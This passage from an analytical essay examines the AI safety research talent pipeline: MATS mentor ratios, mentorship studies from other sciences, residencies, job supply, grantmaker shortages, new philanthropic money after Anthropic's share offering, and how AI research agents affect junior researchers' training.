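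Technical AI safety has probably been growing by 20% to 25% a year. For the number of seniors to grow by 20% a year, each mentor would need to take on nearly eight fellows a year with no loss of quality. If the number of seniors grew by 6% a year and the field by 20%, the number of people per senior would double in under six years.

The model leaves out senior researchers who arrive from other fields and people who learn to lead research during a PhD and never do a fellowship. Both groups would make growth faster. The model also assumes that a mentor with four fellows trains each of them as well as a mentor with two, which Teichman's interviewees doubted, and that fellows who want to stay can find a job with someone there to supervise them.

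### Fewer fellows per mentor

MATS appears to have escaped the shortage of senior mentors. The table uses MATS's own figures, and those for summer 2026 are what it planned before the programme began.

| MATS round | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
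| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

Another count for winter 2023–24 gives 23 mentors, which would lower that ratio to 2.7, but the trend is the same either way.

The number of mentors grew fivefold between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026. Nobody can train senior researchers that quickly, so most of the new mentors must already have been doing research. In the model's terms, m went up much more than S. MATS also had about twice as many mentor applicants as mentors for summer 2025, when 115 people applied and 57 took part.

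Money has sometimes been a tighter limit than the supply of mentors. In winter 2023–24, most MATS mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for because MATS couldn't afford more. MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), a job notice, lists funding, office space, housing and research managers as constraints on how many fellows each mentor can have. But good mentors may still be hard to find. The person MATS hires will headhunt new mentors and judge returning ones partly by their fellows' ratings and later careers.

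The ratio also doesn't show how many fellows each mentor works with. MATS has a large shared stream, called the "megastream", where mentors use a single application form and often supervise projects together. A project can have co-mentors besides its primary mentor. They come to meetings as needed, though some are as involved as the primary mentor. If the 120 fellows of summer 2026 had an average of two and a half mentors each, there would be 300 pairings, and each mentor would work with three fellows on average. That is about the same as in winter 2023–24, if each fellow had only one mentor then.

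So the fall from 3.2 to 1.2 could mean that fellows get far more attention, or that more people each give a little. Fellows in shared streams can at least ask someone else when their mentor is busy, and they hear more than one opinion about their project. But if three people supervise a project, each may assume that one of the others has checked the code.

Mentoring a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than employing one. A MATS mentor commits to about an hour a week for twelve weeks, and MATS selects, pays, houses and helps to manage the fellow. An employer may have to supervise a new researcher for years. Many people could have time to mentor a fellow but not to supervise an employee, so MATS can have enough mentors while the organisations Teichman studied have too few supervisors. In that case, adding mentors to fellowships would mostly move the shortage to the hiring stage.

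Mentoring a fellow for even an hour a week takes time from other work. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, 95% said that another fellow would take time from their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their other fellows. But mentors also get research done through their fellows. In a job notice for its fellowship, Anthropic reported that work with its own fellows and those of similar programmes had recently produced a majority of its alignment team's papers and new hires. That gives the company good reason to let its staff mentor.

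### Mentorship in other sciences

Alignment is too young to show what happens to trainees over a whole career, but older sciences have records of who trained whom. Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, linked such records to the publications of 309,654 chemists, physicists and neuroscientists. They measured each trainee's group size by counting the people who had the same mentor and graduated within five years of the trainee. They counted a trainee as having "survived" in academia if the trainee went on to train at least one other person within 25 years.

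In the 1990s, the survival rate for trainees from the largest quarter of groups was 30 to 40% lower than for trainees from the smallest quarter. The difference remained when Xing and colleagues compared trainees with similar publication records and similar mentors. They think the cause is a lack of attention. In big groups, the trainees who survived had usually written more papers with their mentor than those who dropped out, while small groups showed no clear difference. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a busy mentor may write papers with the trainees who already look most promising.

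Those who did survive a big group tended to train more people and be cited more often than survivors of small groups. Big groups may offer better contacts and projects, or they may push out all but the strongest.

In the model, p × q is the chance that a fellow becomes a mentor, which is close to what Xing and colleagues call survival. If doubling the number of fellows per mentor from two to four lowered this chance by 35%, the number of seniors would grow by about 8% a year, compared with 12% if the chance stayed the same and 6% if mentors kept to two fellows. Larger groups could therefore help the field grow while leaving the typical fellow worse off. This is only a rough guide, because a doctorate lasts years and doctoral students depend on their supervisors far more than fellows depend on their mentors.

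The mentor's career stage also seems to matter. In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) counted how many students were later trained by each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. To estimate how many to expect by chance, they randomly shuffled who had taught whom, keeping everyone's graduation date and number of students the same.

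| Mentor | Students their protégés later trained, compared with expectation |
|---|---|
| Trained fewer than three people | 37% more |
| Trained ten or more, first third of career | 29% more |
| Trained ten or more, last third of career | 31% fewer |

Mentors with few students may give each one more attention, and successful mentors may have less time for each student as they get older. But Malmgren and colleagues point out that students could also be choosing their mentors differently. Students who hoped to train many people themselves might have looked for rising mathematicians who were still early in their careers. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and mathematicians from before 1960 may not resemble researchers who run experiments on language models. The number of students someone trains isn't a measure of quality, although mathematicians with more students also published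 more and were more likely to be members of the US National Academy of Sciences.

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) analysed nearly 40,000 scientists and more than a million papers. They found that mentorship was associated with a two- to fourfold increase in a protégé's chances of winning a prize, joining the National Academy or becoming a star of the field, compared with matched protégés. They also found that protégés did their best work when they left their mentor's research topics and coauthored only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor.

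This is compatible with Xing's finding that trainees do better when they write more papers with their mentor, because Xing and colleagues counted papers written during training, while Ma and colleagues looked at a protégé's research overall. Both results fit a career that begins with close supervision and continues with independent work. A fellowship offers the close supervision, since most fellows work on something their mentor proposed, but it would be a bad sign if they were still working on their mentor's ideas five years later.

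*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) found that, among 18,856 biomedical researchers, postdoctoral mentors contributed more to the researchers' success than doctoral mentors did. If alignment is similar, the supervisor in a fellow's first job may matter more than the supervisor during the fellowship. A shortage of supervisors in the organisations that hire fellows would then do more damage than a shortage of MATS mentors.

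### Research managers

Programs can stretch a mentor's time by giving part of the work to research managers, who are much easier to find. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) calls for two to five years' experience in some mixture of research, policy, mentoring and managing projects or people, so a good project manager from a technology company could qualify without having done alignment research. The job pays $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley, and some managers lead a team of one to four others.

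But the managers don't seem to save mentors much time. In winter 2023–24, the median mentor reported gaining four productive hours from research management over the ten-week programme. The average was about nine hours, probably because a few mentors gained a lot. Both are less than the ten hours a mentor would need to spend an hour a week with one more fellow.

Fellows gained more: the median fellow reported ten extra productive hours and thought they had accomplished 10% more. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have given fellows this help themselves, 57% said probably not. Managers therefore mostly provide support that fellows would otherwise go without. That is a good reason to employ managers, but it does little to increase the number of fellows each mentor can take.

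All these figures are people's own estimates, and the managers may have improved since then. When MATS asked what skills the managers could develop, 40% of the mentors who had a manager suggested more research experience. A manager who can tell whether an experiment is worth running would save a mentor much more time, but the people who can do that are also the ones who could become mentors.

### Supervising fellows in groups

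Meeting five fellows individually for an hour each takes a mentor five hours a week, while a two-hour meeting with all five leaves only 24 minutes for each project. Mentors combine individual and group meetings in different ways. Arthur Conmy uses his weekly hour for a group meeting and often arranges separate conversations when something comes up. In the megastream, some teams also meet daily without their mentors.

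Groups work best when everyone needs the same thing. Neel Nanda can show 30 people how he investigates a model as easily as he can show one, which is why his online phase can be so much larger than his stream in the main programme. Fellows can also find mistakes in each other's code and ask the obvious questions before the mentor arrives. But if one fellow has a strange result and doesn't know whether to spend another week on it, somebody experienced has to look at it, and that takes no less time in a larger group.

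The evidence is better for sharing fellows among several mentors. In *A genealogical approach to academic success*, Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020) studied the careers of over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Students with several supervisors went on to train more students of their own than those with only one. When the supervisors had very different expertise, students were more likely to train many people later, but also more likely to train nobody. Wuestman and colleagues suggest that combining unrelated ideas often fails and occasionally leads to something new.

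The megastream's co-mentors may therefore be good for fellows, but they don't relieve the shortage, because a meeting with two mentors takes twice as much mentor time as a meeting with one.

### Former fellows as mentors

MATS has about 630 alumni. If three quarters of them (roughly 470 people) still work in the field and one in five of those mentored, there would be about 94 mentors, nearly as many as MATS had in summer 2026. Several former fellows already mentor, including Nina Panickssery and Alex Cloud.

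Malmgren's study of mathematicians gives some reason to think that early-career mentors can do well. They usually have fewer fellows and may remember better what confuses beginners. They also improve with practice. In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors estimated that their mentoring ability had increased by 18% on average during the programme, although some were mentoring at MATS for the first time and had the most to learn.

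In the model, letting fellows mentor after two years instead of four would raise growth only from 6% to 7%. But if the change also persuaded more of them to mentor, so that q rose from 0.3 to 0.45, growth would reach about 11%. Most of the benefit comes from having more alumni mentor rather than having them start sooner.

Some of them may not be ready to mentor. An experienced mentor can give quick advice because they have seen many projects fail, but someone two years out of a fellowship may have finished only three or four. They might be very good at helping a fellow run experiments but poor at advising them on which question to ask. It is also hard to tell who is ready. Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision.

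Dividing the mentoring would avoid some of this. A former fellow could meet the new one several times a week and deal with most problems, while a senior researcher approves the topic and looks at the results every few weeks. MATS could already do this in its shared streams by making the former fellow a co-mentor. A senior researcher who gives each project half an hour a week could oversee twice as many projects as one who gives each an hour. The former fellow would also get to watch the senior researcher choose problems.

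### Recruiting experienced researchers

The field can also look for people who have already learned to lead research in another subject. MATS and Anthropic both opened applications for residencies in 2026. Residencies are longer or better paid than fellowships and are meant for people with more experience.

MATS will take up to 30 residents a year, for 6 to 24 months each. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, they will earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year, have no fixed limit on computing, and pursue their own research agendas. Residents work in blocks of about twelve weeks, each followed by a review. Experts from AI companies and government institutes act as advisors. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, they advise mainly on admission and at reviews, and don't supervise residents day to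 day.

Residents will therefore use little of other seniors' time, but someone new to alignment could spend most of a block on a bad problem unless they ask an advisor about it before the review.

Not all 30 places will bring new senior researchers into the field. MATS has divided the residency into three tracks. The Bridge track is for people such as machine learning professors and senior industry researchers who want to move into AI safety, but it is also open to recent PhDs and to MATS alumni who can't yet join an AI company. The Anchor track offers a two-year research post as an alternative to a PhD or postdoc. The Incubation track is for founders of new agendas or organisations.

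Suppose ten of the 30 residents were experienced people from other fields, and all ten stayed. If the 100 MATS mentors of summer 2026 were 30% of all seniors, as in the model, there would be about 330 seniors, and ten more would add 3% a year. The model's fellowships add nearly 11% a year before departures, so the ten residents would add more than a quarter as much. It is too early to tell whether such people will come. MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates* says final decisions will be made by the end of 2026, and the first residents will start in early 2027.

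Anthropic wants to recruit professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and very senior engineers as residents, and doesn't require a background in machine learning. They stay for six weeks, three months or six months, on pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic argues that choosing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more as models improve, and that senior people from other quantitative fields are often already good at both. Many of its own senior researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers.

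A physicist who knows how to design an experiment that separates two explanations can do the same with a language model. But the physicist won't know which approaches to alignment have already failed, or why. Anthropic evidently expects this, because it gives residents time to study, has them work on problems its own researchers have outlined, and pairs each of them with a mentor. The possible mentors include Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger, who also supervise MATS fellows, so at first the residents will compete with the fellows for the mentors' time.

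Residents may make up for the mentor time they use sooner than MATS fellows do. A resident who gets an hour a week for six months uses 26 hours of a mentor's time. If half of all residents stay in the field and become mentors, each new mentor takes 52 hours of mentoring. A MATS fellow gets about 12 hours during the main programme, and in the model 22.5% of fellows eventually become mentors, so each new mentor takes 53 hours. The two figures are almost equal before counting the extension that most fellows take, and residents wouldn't need another four years before they could mentor.

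Residents cost more than fellows. Six months at Anthropic's rates comes to $175,000 to $250,000 per resident, or $350,000 to $500,000 per new mentor if half of the residents become mentors. A MATS fellow receives $19,200 for twelve weeks, and about three quarters of fellows go on to a six-month extension at $7,680 a month. Their stipends come to about $240,000 per new mentor, excluding housing and computing. If mentors are as scarce as Teichman's interviewees think, the extra money could be worth spending to get them four years earlier. However, neither MATS nor Anthropic lists mentoring among a resident's duties, and a professor who has just left a department full of doctoral students may prefer to do research.

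## Jobs, managers and funding for the people who are trained

Research fellowships were expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, according to *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, an announcement from Kairos and Constellation. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time workers in the field in 2025, so it would have to roughly triple in a year to employ every fellow.

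The two figures measure different things. McAleese counted full-time equivalents, while Kairos and Constellation counted places on 20 programmes, including part-time ones such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp. Their figure is also a projection, partly extrapolated from data up to late 2024. Many students go back to university after a programme. Someone who did SPAR in spring and MATS in summer counts twice. Among more than 600 alumni of nine later-stage fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other.

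If about a fifth of fellows did a second programme in 2026, the places went to roughly 1,650 to 2,050 people. If half of them wanted a full-time job straight away, which is a guess, there were 800 to 1,000 job-seekers. The table shows how many jobs the field's growth would create for them.

| Size of the field | New jobs at 20% growth | New jobs at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 (McAleese's count) | 220 | 440 |
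| 2,200 | 440 | 880 |
| 3,300 | 660 | 1,320 |

By McAleese's count, between two and five fellows would compete for each new job. The largest estimate of the field's size may be closer to the truth, since Kairos and Constellation write of "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred other staff. Even at that size, there would be enough jobs only if the field grew quickly, and fellows also compete with experienced engineers and people finishing doctorates. Some more jobs open up when people leave. Many fellows therefore probably can't find a job in the field within a year, but the figures don't support the idea that nearly all of them are surplus.

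### How organisations choose whom to hire

An organisation with little time to supervise a new researcher has to choose carefully. The people Teichman interviewed for MATS therefore rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on a strong reference from a colleague whose judgement they trust. They learn less from degrees, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references hardly help, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

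A fellowship lets a candidate work for several months with someone whose opinion employers trust. It can also serve as a long trial for a single employer. Over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows went on to work there full time. For everyone else, getting a good reference depends partly on which mentor they happened to have. A capable person whom nobody in the field knows may have no way to prove their ability.

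Fellowships lead less easily to jobs on the teams at frontier AI companies that turn safety research into changes to the product. These teams have to make a model less harmful without making it worse at programming or following instructions, and Teichman reports that people can't study this work from outside the companies. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers, who already know the systems. Teichman's interviewees suggested giving fellows a large shared codebase to work on, which would at least teach them to find their way around other people's code.

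Some of them also wanted to watch job candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship allows. Others wanted four-week work trials, which they thought could screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research.

Suppose an employer has one job to fill and 48 weeks of supervision to spend on choosing. It could watch four candidates for twelve weeks each, or twelve candidates for four weeks each. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of four people is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twelve is 1.63 above it. But the employer sees only how the trial went, so

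expected ability of the person hired = correlation between trial result and ability × 1.03 (long trials) or 1.63 (short trials)

Short trials therefore do better as long as their correlation with ability is at least 63% of the correlation for long trials. That seems likely for a job that mostly involves running experiments somebody else has designed, because a supervisor can see within a month whether the code works. Long trials are probably better for researchers who will choose their own problems, since a bad choice may take months to show. An employer could also use a short trial to decide who gets a longer one.

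Short trials are harder on candidates than fellowships are. Someone who fails to get a job after a fellowship may still have a paper and a reference, while a four-week trial will usually produce neither. People who already have a job would have to leave it or use up their holiday to do a trial.

Mentors already observe many fellows for longer. A MATS fellow who takes the first extension spends about nine months in the programme, but an employer who doesn't know the mentor gets little benefit from the mentor's observations. Teichman therefore recommends that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence.

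This is the cheapest of the proposals and probably worth trying, but employers would learn less from the form than it seems. In the anonymous analysis of MATS's selection, mentors' separate scores mostly rose and fell together. Mentors also want their fellows to find work, so they would have a reason to score generously if employers could see the scores. To interpret a score, employers would need to know how that mentor had rated other fellows and how those fellows had later performed.

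### The shortage of people who are not researchers

Organisations also need people to run them. People in the field use "generalist" for anyone who manages programmes, staff or operations, builds the field, or founds and leads an organisation. Kairos and Constellation report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. They say a generalist vacancy may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the basic requirements: general competence, commitment to the mission, and enough knowledge of AI safety.

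Żurek found that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce, and a growing organisation without one may be unable to take on more researchers. Candidates tend to be committed or experienced, but not both. The shortage doesn't extend to accountants and lawyers, because organisations can hire ones who know nothing about AI safety. But a programme manager who decides which fellows or projects to support needs to know the field.

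The evidence for all this is thin. Kairos and Constellation drew on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and didn't name the organisations with unfilled posts. They were also advertising a programme to train generalists. Żurek had been around AI safety for four months and relied partly on five unpublished interviews.

Other observers described a less uniform situation. *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (Linnik and Ismaili, 2026) drew on eight interviews, mainly with field-building and governance organisations. One small research organisation had solved its problem by hiring someone through a referral. A reader who runs a career bootcamp was surprised to hear of a shortage, because the bootcamp attracts many accomplished professionals who want to move into the field.

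How scarce generalists are depends largely on how much employers expect them to know about AI safety. Żurek thinks almost nobody outside the community knows the field well enough for even a junior field-building job. A reader replied that the environmental and labour movements have been building organisations for generations. Several of Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. If these interviewees are right, employers are turning away people they could use. An organisation could test this by hiring an experienced charity manager and allowing two months for reading and meetings before judging their work.

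Training programmes concentrate on researchers. Kairos and Constellation counted only seven programmes for other work, with about 300 participants in 2026. These programmes cover journalism, communications, entrepreneurship, policy in Washington and Brussels, and university organising. Kairos and Constellation estimate that only 5 to 10 field-builders a year find jobs through the existing routes.

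The imbalance alone doesn't prove a shortage, because 300 places against 2,000 to 2,500 is roughly one to eight, close to the present ratio of a few hundred generalists to a few thousand researchers. A better argument is that fellowships provide the contacts, knowledge and evidence of commitment that employers want, but select people for research. A good manager who is a mediocre researcher therefore misses out on all three, while a good researcher may end up managing people despite having little talent for it.

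Some people who hire for technical teams defend this arrangement. They say they can teach a researcher to manage, but can't teach a manager enough mathematics and computer science to decide which research matters. That is a good reason to look for research leads among researchers, but it applies much less to hiring someone to run a fellowship's housing, admissions and staff.

Pay may also discourage people from leading. In most organisations the chief executive earns more and has more prestige than the specialists. Żurek argues that in AI safety a technical researcher often does as well as someone who founds or runs an organisation, with less risk and responsibility.

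### Policy and security specialists

Policy organisations want people who understand both AI and government, and people with political experience. Teichman's interviewees said many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. Reading helps only a little, because much of the job is knowing when to raise an idea and how to work with people who disagree. The interviewees recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks.

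American policy jobs may also require things no fellowship can supply, such as living in Washington, US citizenship or a security clearance. Żurek found 15 to 20 policy fellowships, which she guessed train several hundred people a year. But the most thorough public account of what policy employers want dates from 2023, so nobody can say with much confidence which specialists are missing now.

The demand for information security is clearer. Nearly half of the AI company vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security skills, according to an analysis that Żurek cites, yet very few programmes teach them to people entering AI safety. Żurek adds that future demand is hard to predict because AI is getting better at finding software flaws.

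### Training generalists and creating employers

Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, planned for 15 to 30 people from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and writing project proposals, then carry out a project with a budget and advice from experienced generalists. A resident might set up recruitment for two or three small organisations, or design a fund that pays for independent researchers' computing. Employers can then judge residents by their projects as well as their CVs.

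The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within 12 months of the programme's end, so the result won't be clear until August 2027. If 15 people got jobs they wouldn't otherwise have found, the programme would more than double the current flow of field-builders. Some residents can continue for another three months.

MATS has also added a track for founding and field-building, and the Astra fellowship has a few field-building places. Żurek held one of these places for six months and can't imagine having entered field-building from outside without something similar.

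New organisations could help with both problems by giving generalists something to run and fellows somewhere to work. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and programmes at Constellation and BlueDot support people who want to start one. Some organisations also grow out of research fellowships, as Apollo Research did from MATS. Żurek guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organisations a year, and that perhaps only a few have much effect. If 20 survived and each hired five people, they would create 100 jobs, which would help, but there are 800 or more job-seekers.

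It is unclear whether the field lacks founders. Żurek found no solid data on this, and no incubator that had reported a lack of good candidates. Admission to incubators often depends on credibility earned through research, so they may not see many potential founders with other backgrounds.

A recent case suggests that at least some potential founders will come forward if they are invited directly. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a two-week programme in San Francisco for people looking for a co-founder. The organisers learned about a week before the start that they had funding. They advertised everywhere they could and got five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. Then they emailed suitable people directly, filled 30 places and turned some good candidates away. The programme began in December 2026, so it is too early to know whether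 any of the 30 will found an organisation, or whether it will be a good one.

### Who decides where the money goes

Many jobs outside AI companies and governments depend on philanthropic grants. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. At $250,000 per person, $1 billion would fund 4,000 jobs for a year. Grants also pay for computing, courses and campaigns, but the amount of funding no longer looks like the main obstacle to creating jobs.

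Grantmakers still have to choose which projects to fund. They find applicants, judge their plans, check their records with people who have worked with them, and decide how much money to recommend. Julian Hazell of the Astralis Foundation, whom Żurek cites, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that money goes unspent because there are too few grantmakers. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says Coefficient Giving regularly hires fewer people than it planned. It extended the deadline for its May 2026 hiring round because too few people had applied.

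Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes been a temporary grantmaker for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, didn't see why this should stop the funding. He named five established organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary grantmakers spend a month or two looking into applicants and then distribute millions of dollars.

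Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because its next project isn't good enough, or because nobody has had time to review it. He also expects the new staff to spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and finding someone to build it, which takes much longer than answering applications. Another reader calculated that there were already about 28 AI safety workers per grantmaker, which seemed manageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that the relevant number is how many people could work in the field if they had funding.

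Muehlhauser's explanation is convincing for new projects, where a grantmaker may spend weeks looking for a founder. For established organisations, the delay depends partly on how closely Coefficient Giving chooses to examine each grant. It could spend faster with the same staff if it accepted more mistakes.

The grantmakers who fund new jobs are also short of managers, which limits their own hiring. Muehlhauser says generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, but a team can take only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers.

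The field also depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety through 2024, according to an estimate that 80,000 Hours cites. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and has funded MATS, Kairos and BlueDot. The same funder may pay for a person's first course, fellowship and first job. If it rules out a type of project, people who want to do that work may have nowhere else to apply for funding and will have trouble finding a job. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Good Ventures, has stopped funding some causes before.

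### What Anthropic's share offering has changed

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which made many of its employees rich. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company has also set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund.

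Other employees have pledged shares too. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff give, and one for each that newer staff give. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's contribution at about $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*.

Little of this is available for AI safety jobs yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price may fall before then. The public benefit fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Employees may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare, and some will put their shares into accounts that let them choose a charity later. But TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety research will be among the main beneficiaries.

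Expectations had changed well before the offering. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* recounts that in late 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, reasoned that if a lot of money was coming soon, small donations would do more good right away than later. The same reasoning favours training managers and grantmakers before the money arrives.

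AI safety could need many more grantmakers. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that donors connected with AI companies might give at least $37 billion a year to all causes. If 5% of that, or $1.85 billion a year, went to AI safety, and each grantmaker handled $30 million to $100 million a year, the field would need 19 to 62 more grantmakers, roughly as many as it has now.

New donors would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures' money, but it might still depend on the judgement of Coefficient Giving, which already advises dozens of other funders. The new donors would also share an employer, Anthropic. The forum post *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* asks what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. A fellow who wants to investigate Anthropic's safety record might then find that most available jobs depend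 on money from people who own its shares.

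## What automated research does to junior training

More money will create jobs for fellows only if employers still want people for the work fellows learn to do. In many first jobs in alignment, people run experiments that someone more senior has designed. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor, now do a growing share of that work.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

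In 2024 MATS asked 31 research leaders, hiring managers and other senior people about the staffing needs of technical safety teams. It sorted researchers into three types, which Ryan Kidd describes in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

| Type | What they do | Kidd's examples | Who wanted them in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
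| Iterator | Runs and refines experiments on an existing agenda | Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda | Most employers |
| Connector | Turns theory into a new research agenda | Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris | Almost nobody |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects so that others get more done | MATS research managers | Mostly organisations with 10 to 30 staff |

Employers rarely looked for connectors because the good ones usually had jobs already, often leading organisations of their own.

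When John Teichman interviewed employers for MATS in late 2025, technical teams still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. Demand for amplifiers was also growing. In a comment on the study, Teichman added that AI companies now want someone between an iterator and a connector, or at least an iterator with exceptional research taste. Kidd expects amplifiers to be the most sought-after type within a year or two. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so it is hard to know how reliable these predictions are.

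The interviewees also said that senior engineers get far more out of AI agents than juniors do. An experienced engineer notices when an agent has designed a program badly and tells it what to fix. Juniors often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors to carry out technical work, and more people who can choose problems, work well with others and direct AI systems.

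Kidd is more hopeful about young people, who have used the newest tools constantly and may be better with them than someone with a long career. Both views could be right, since getting an agent to run an experiment and judging whether to believe the result are different skills.

### What agents can already do

The best measurements come from inside OpenAI. According to the November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The next table combines these results with others from the same report, as cited in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows cover broad kinds of work and others cover narrower tasks.

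| Work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). Agents also look much less capable when the work has to be reliable. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that they reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on public benchmarks would suggest tasks more than 30 times as long.

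A researcher who gives agents ten three-hour tasks can therefore expect four or five to succeed, and has to work out which ones did, because work that looks finished may still contain serious mistakes. This explains why senior people benefit more from agents, and why a junior who can't check an agent's work adds little to it.

In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. A beginner would presumably have done worse. Yet the time OpenAI's staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, partly through hiring. Agents haven't reduced the demand for safety researchers there so far, although OpenAI's figures don't show how many of the new hires were juniors.

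### Whether juniors still learn

Fellows learn to judge experiments partly by running them. Someone who has spent two days tracing a surprising result to a bug will be more suspicious of the next surprising result. If an agent finds the bug, the fellow may learn only that the problem is gone.

On the other hand, agents could give fellows much more practice at choosing research problems. If agents shortened a six-month project to two months, a fellow would find out three times as often whether a problem had been worth choosing. OpenAI's researchers can already test some experimental tools in one day instead of several.

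However, fellows can't afford to use as much AI as OpenAI's researchers do. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, the $16,000 monthly computing allowance for technical fellows at MATS would last about a week.

Experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes several of them. When Shen and Tamkin had professional engineers learn a new programming library, those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster. But in Contractor and Reyes's study of 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile.

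How people used the AI seems to matter most. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the gains went mainly to people who asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar split. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people solving logic puzzles improved more if they did more of the reasoning themselves while help was available. But participants in these studies chose how to use the AI, so those who chose to do more of the thinking may already have been better learners.

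Competitive programming provides a longer record. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a practice website from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among recent users who went on to the ICPC, a programming contest that doesn't allow AI, those whose practice showed the largest increase in these signs tended to do better. Yao's explanation is that people who let AI do their practising never qualified. If so, the result shows that some people learn well with AI, but not that most do.

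All of these tasks have answers that somebody can check, unlike the choice of a research problem. A fellow could still keep some of the practice by writing down what they expect an experiment to show before an agent runs it. They would still find out whether they had understood the problem, without having to type the code themselves.

### More questions answered, more work to check

Agents can answer many questions that juniors used to take to colleagues. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports fewer posts in one of the main channels where the company's researchers ask for technical help. Attendance also fell at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. A mentor who has one hour a week for a fellow would rather not spend any of it on software errors.

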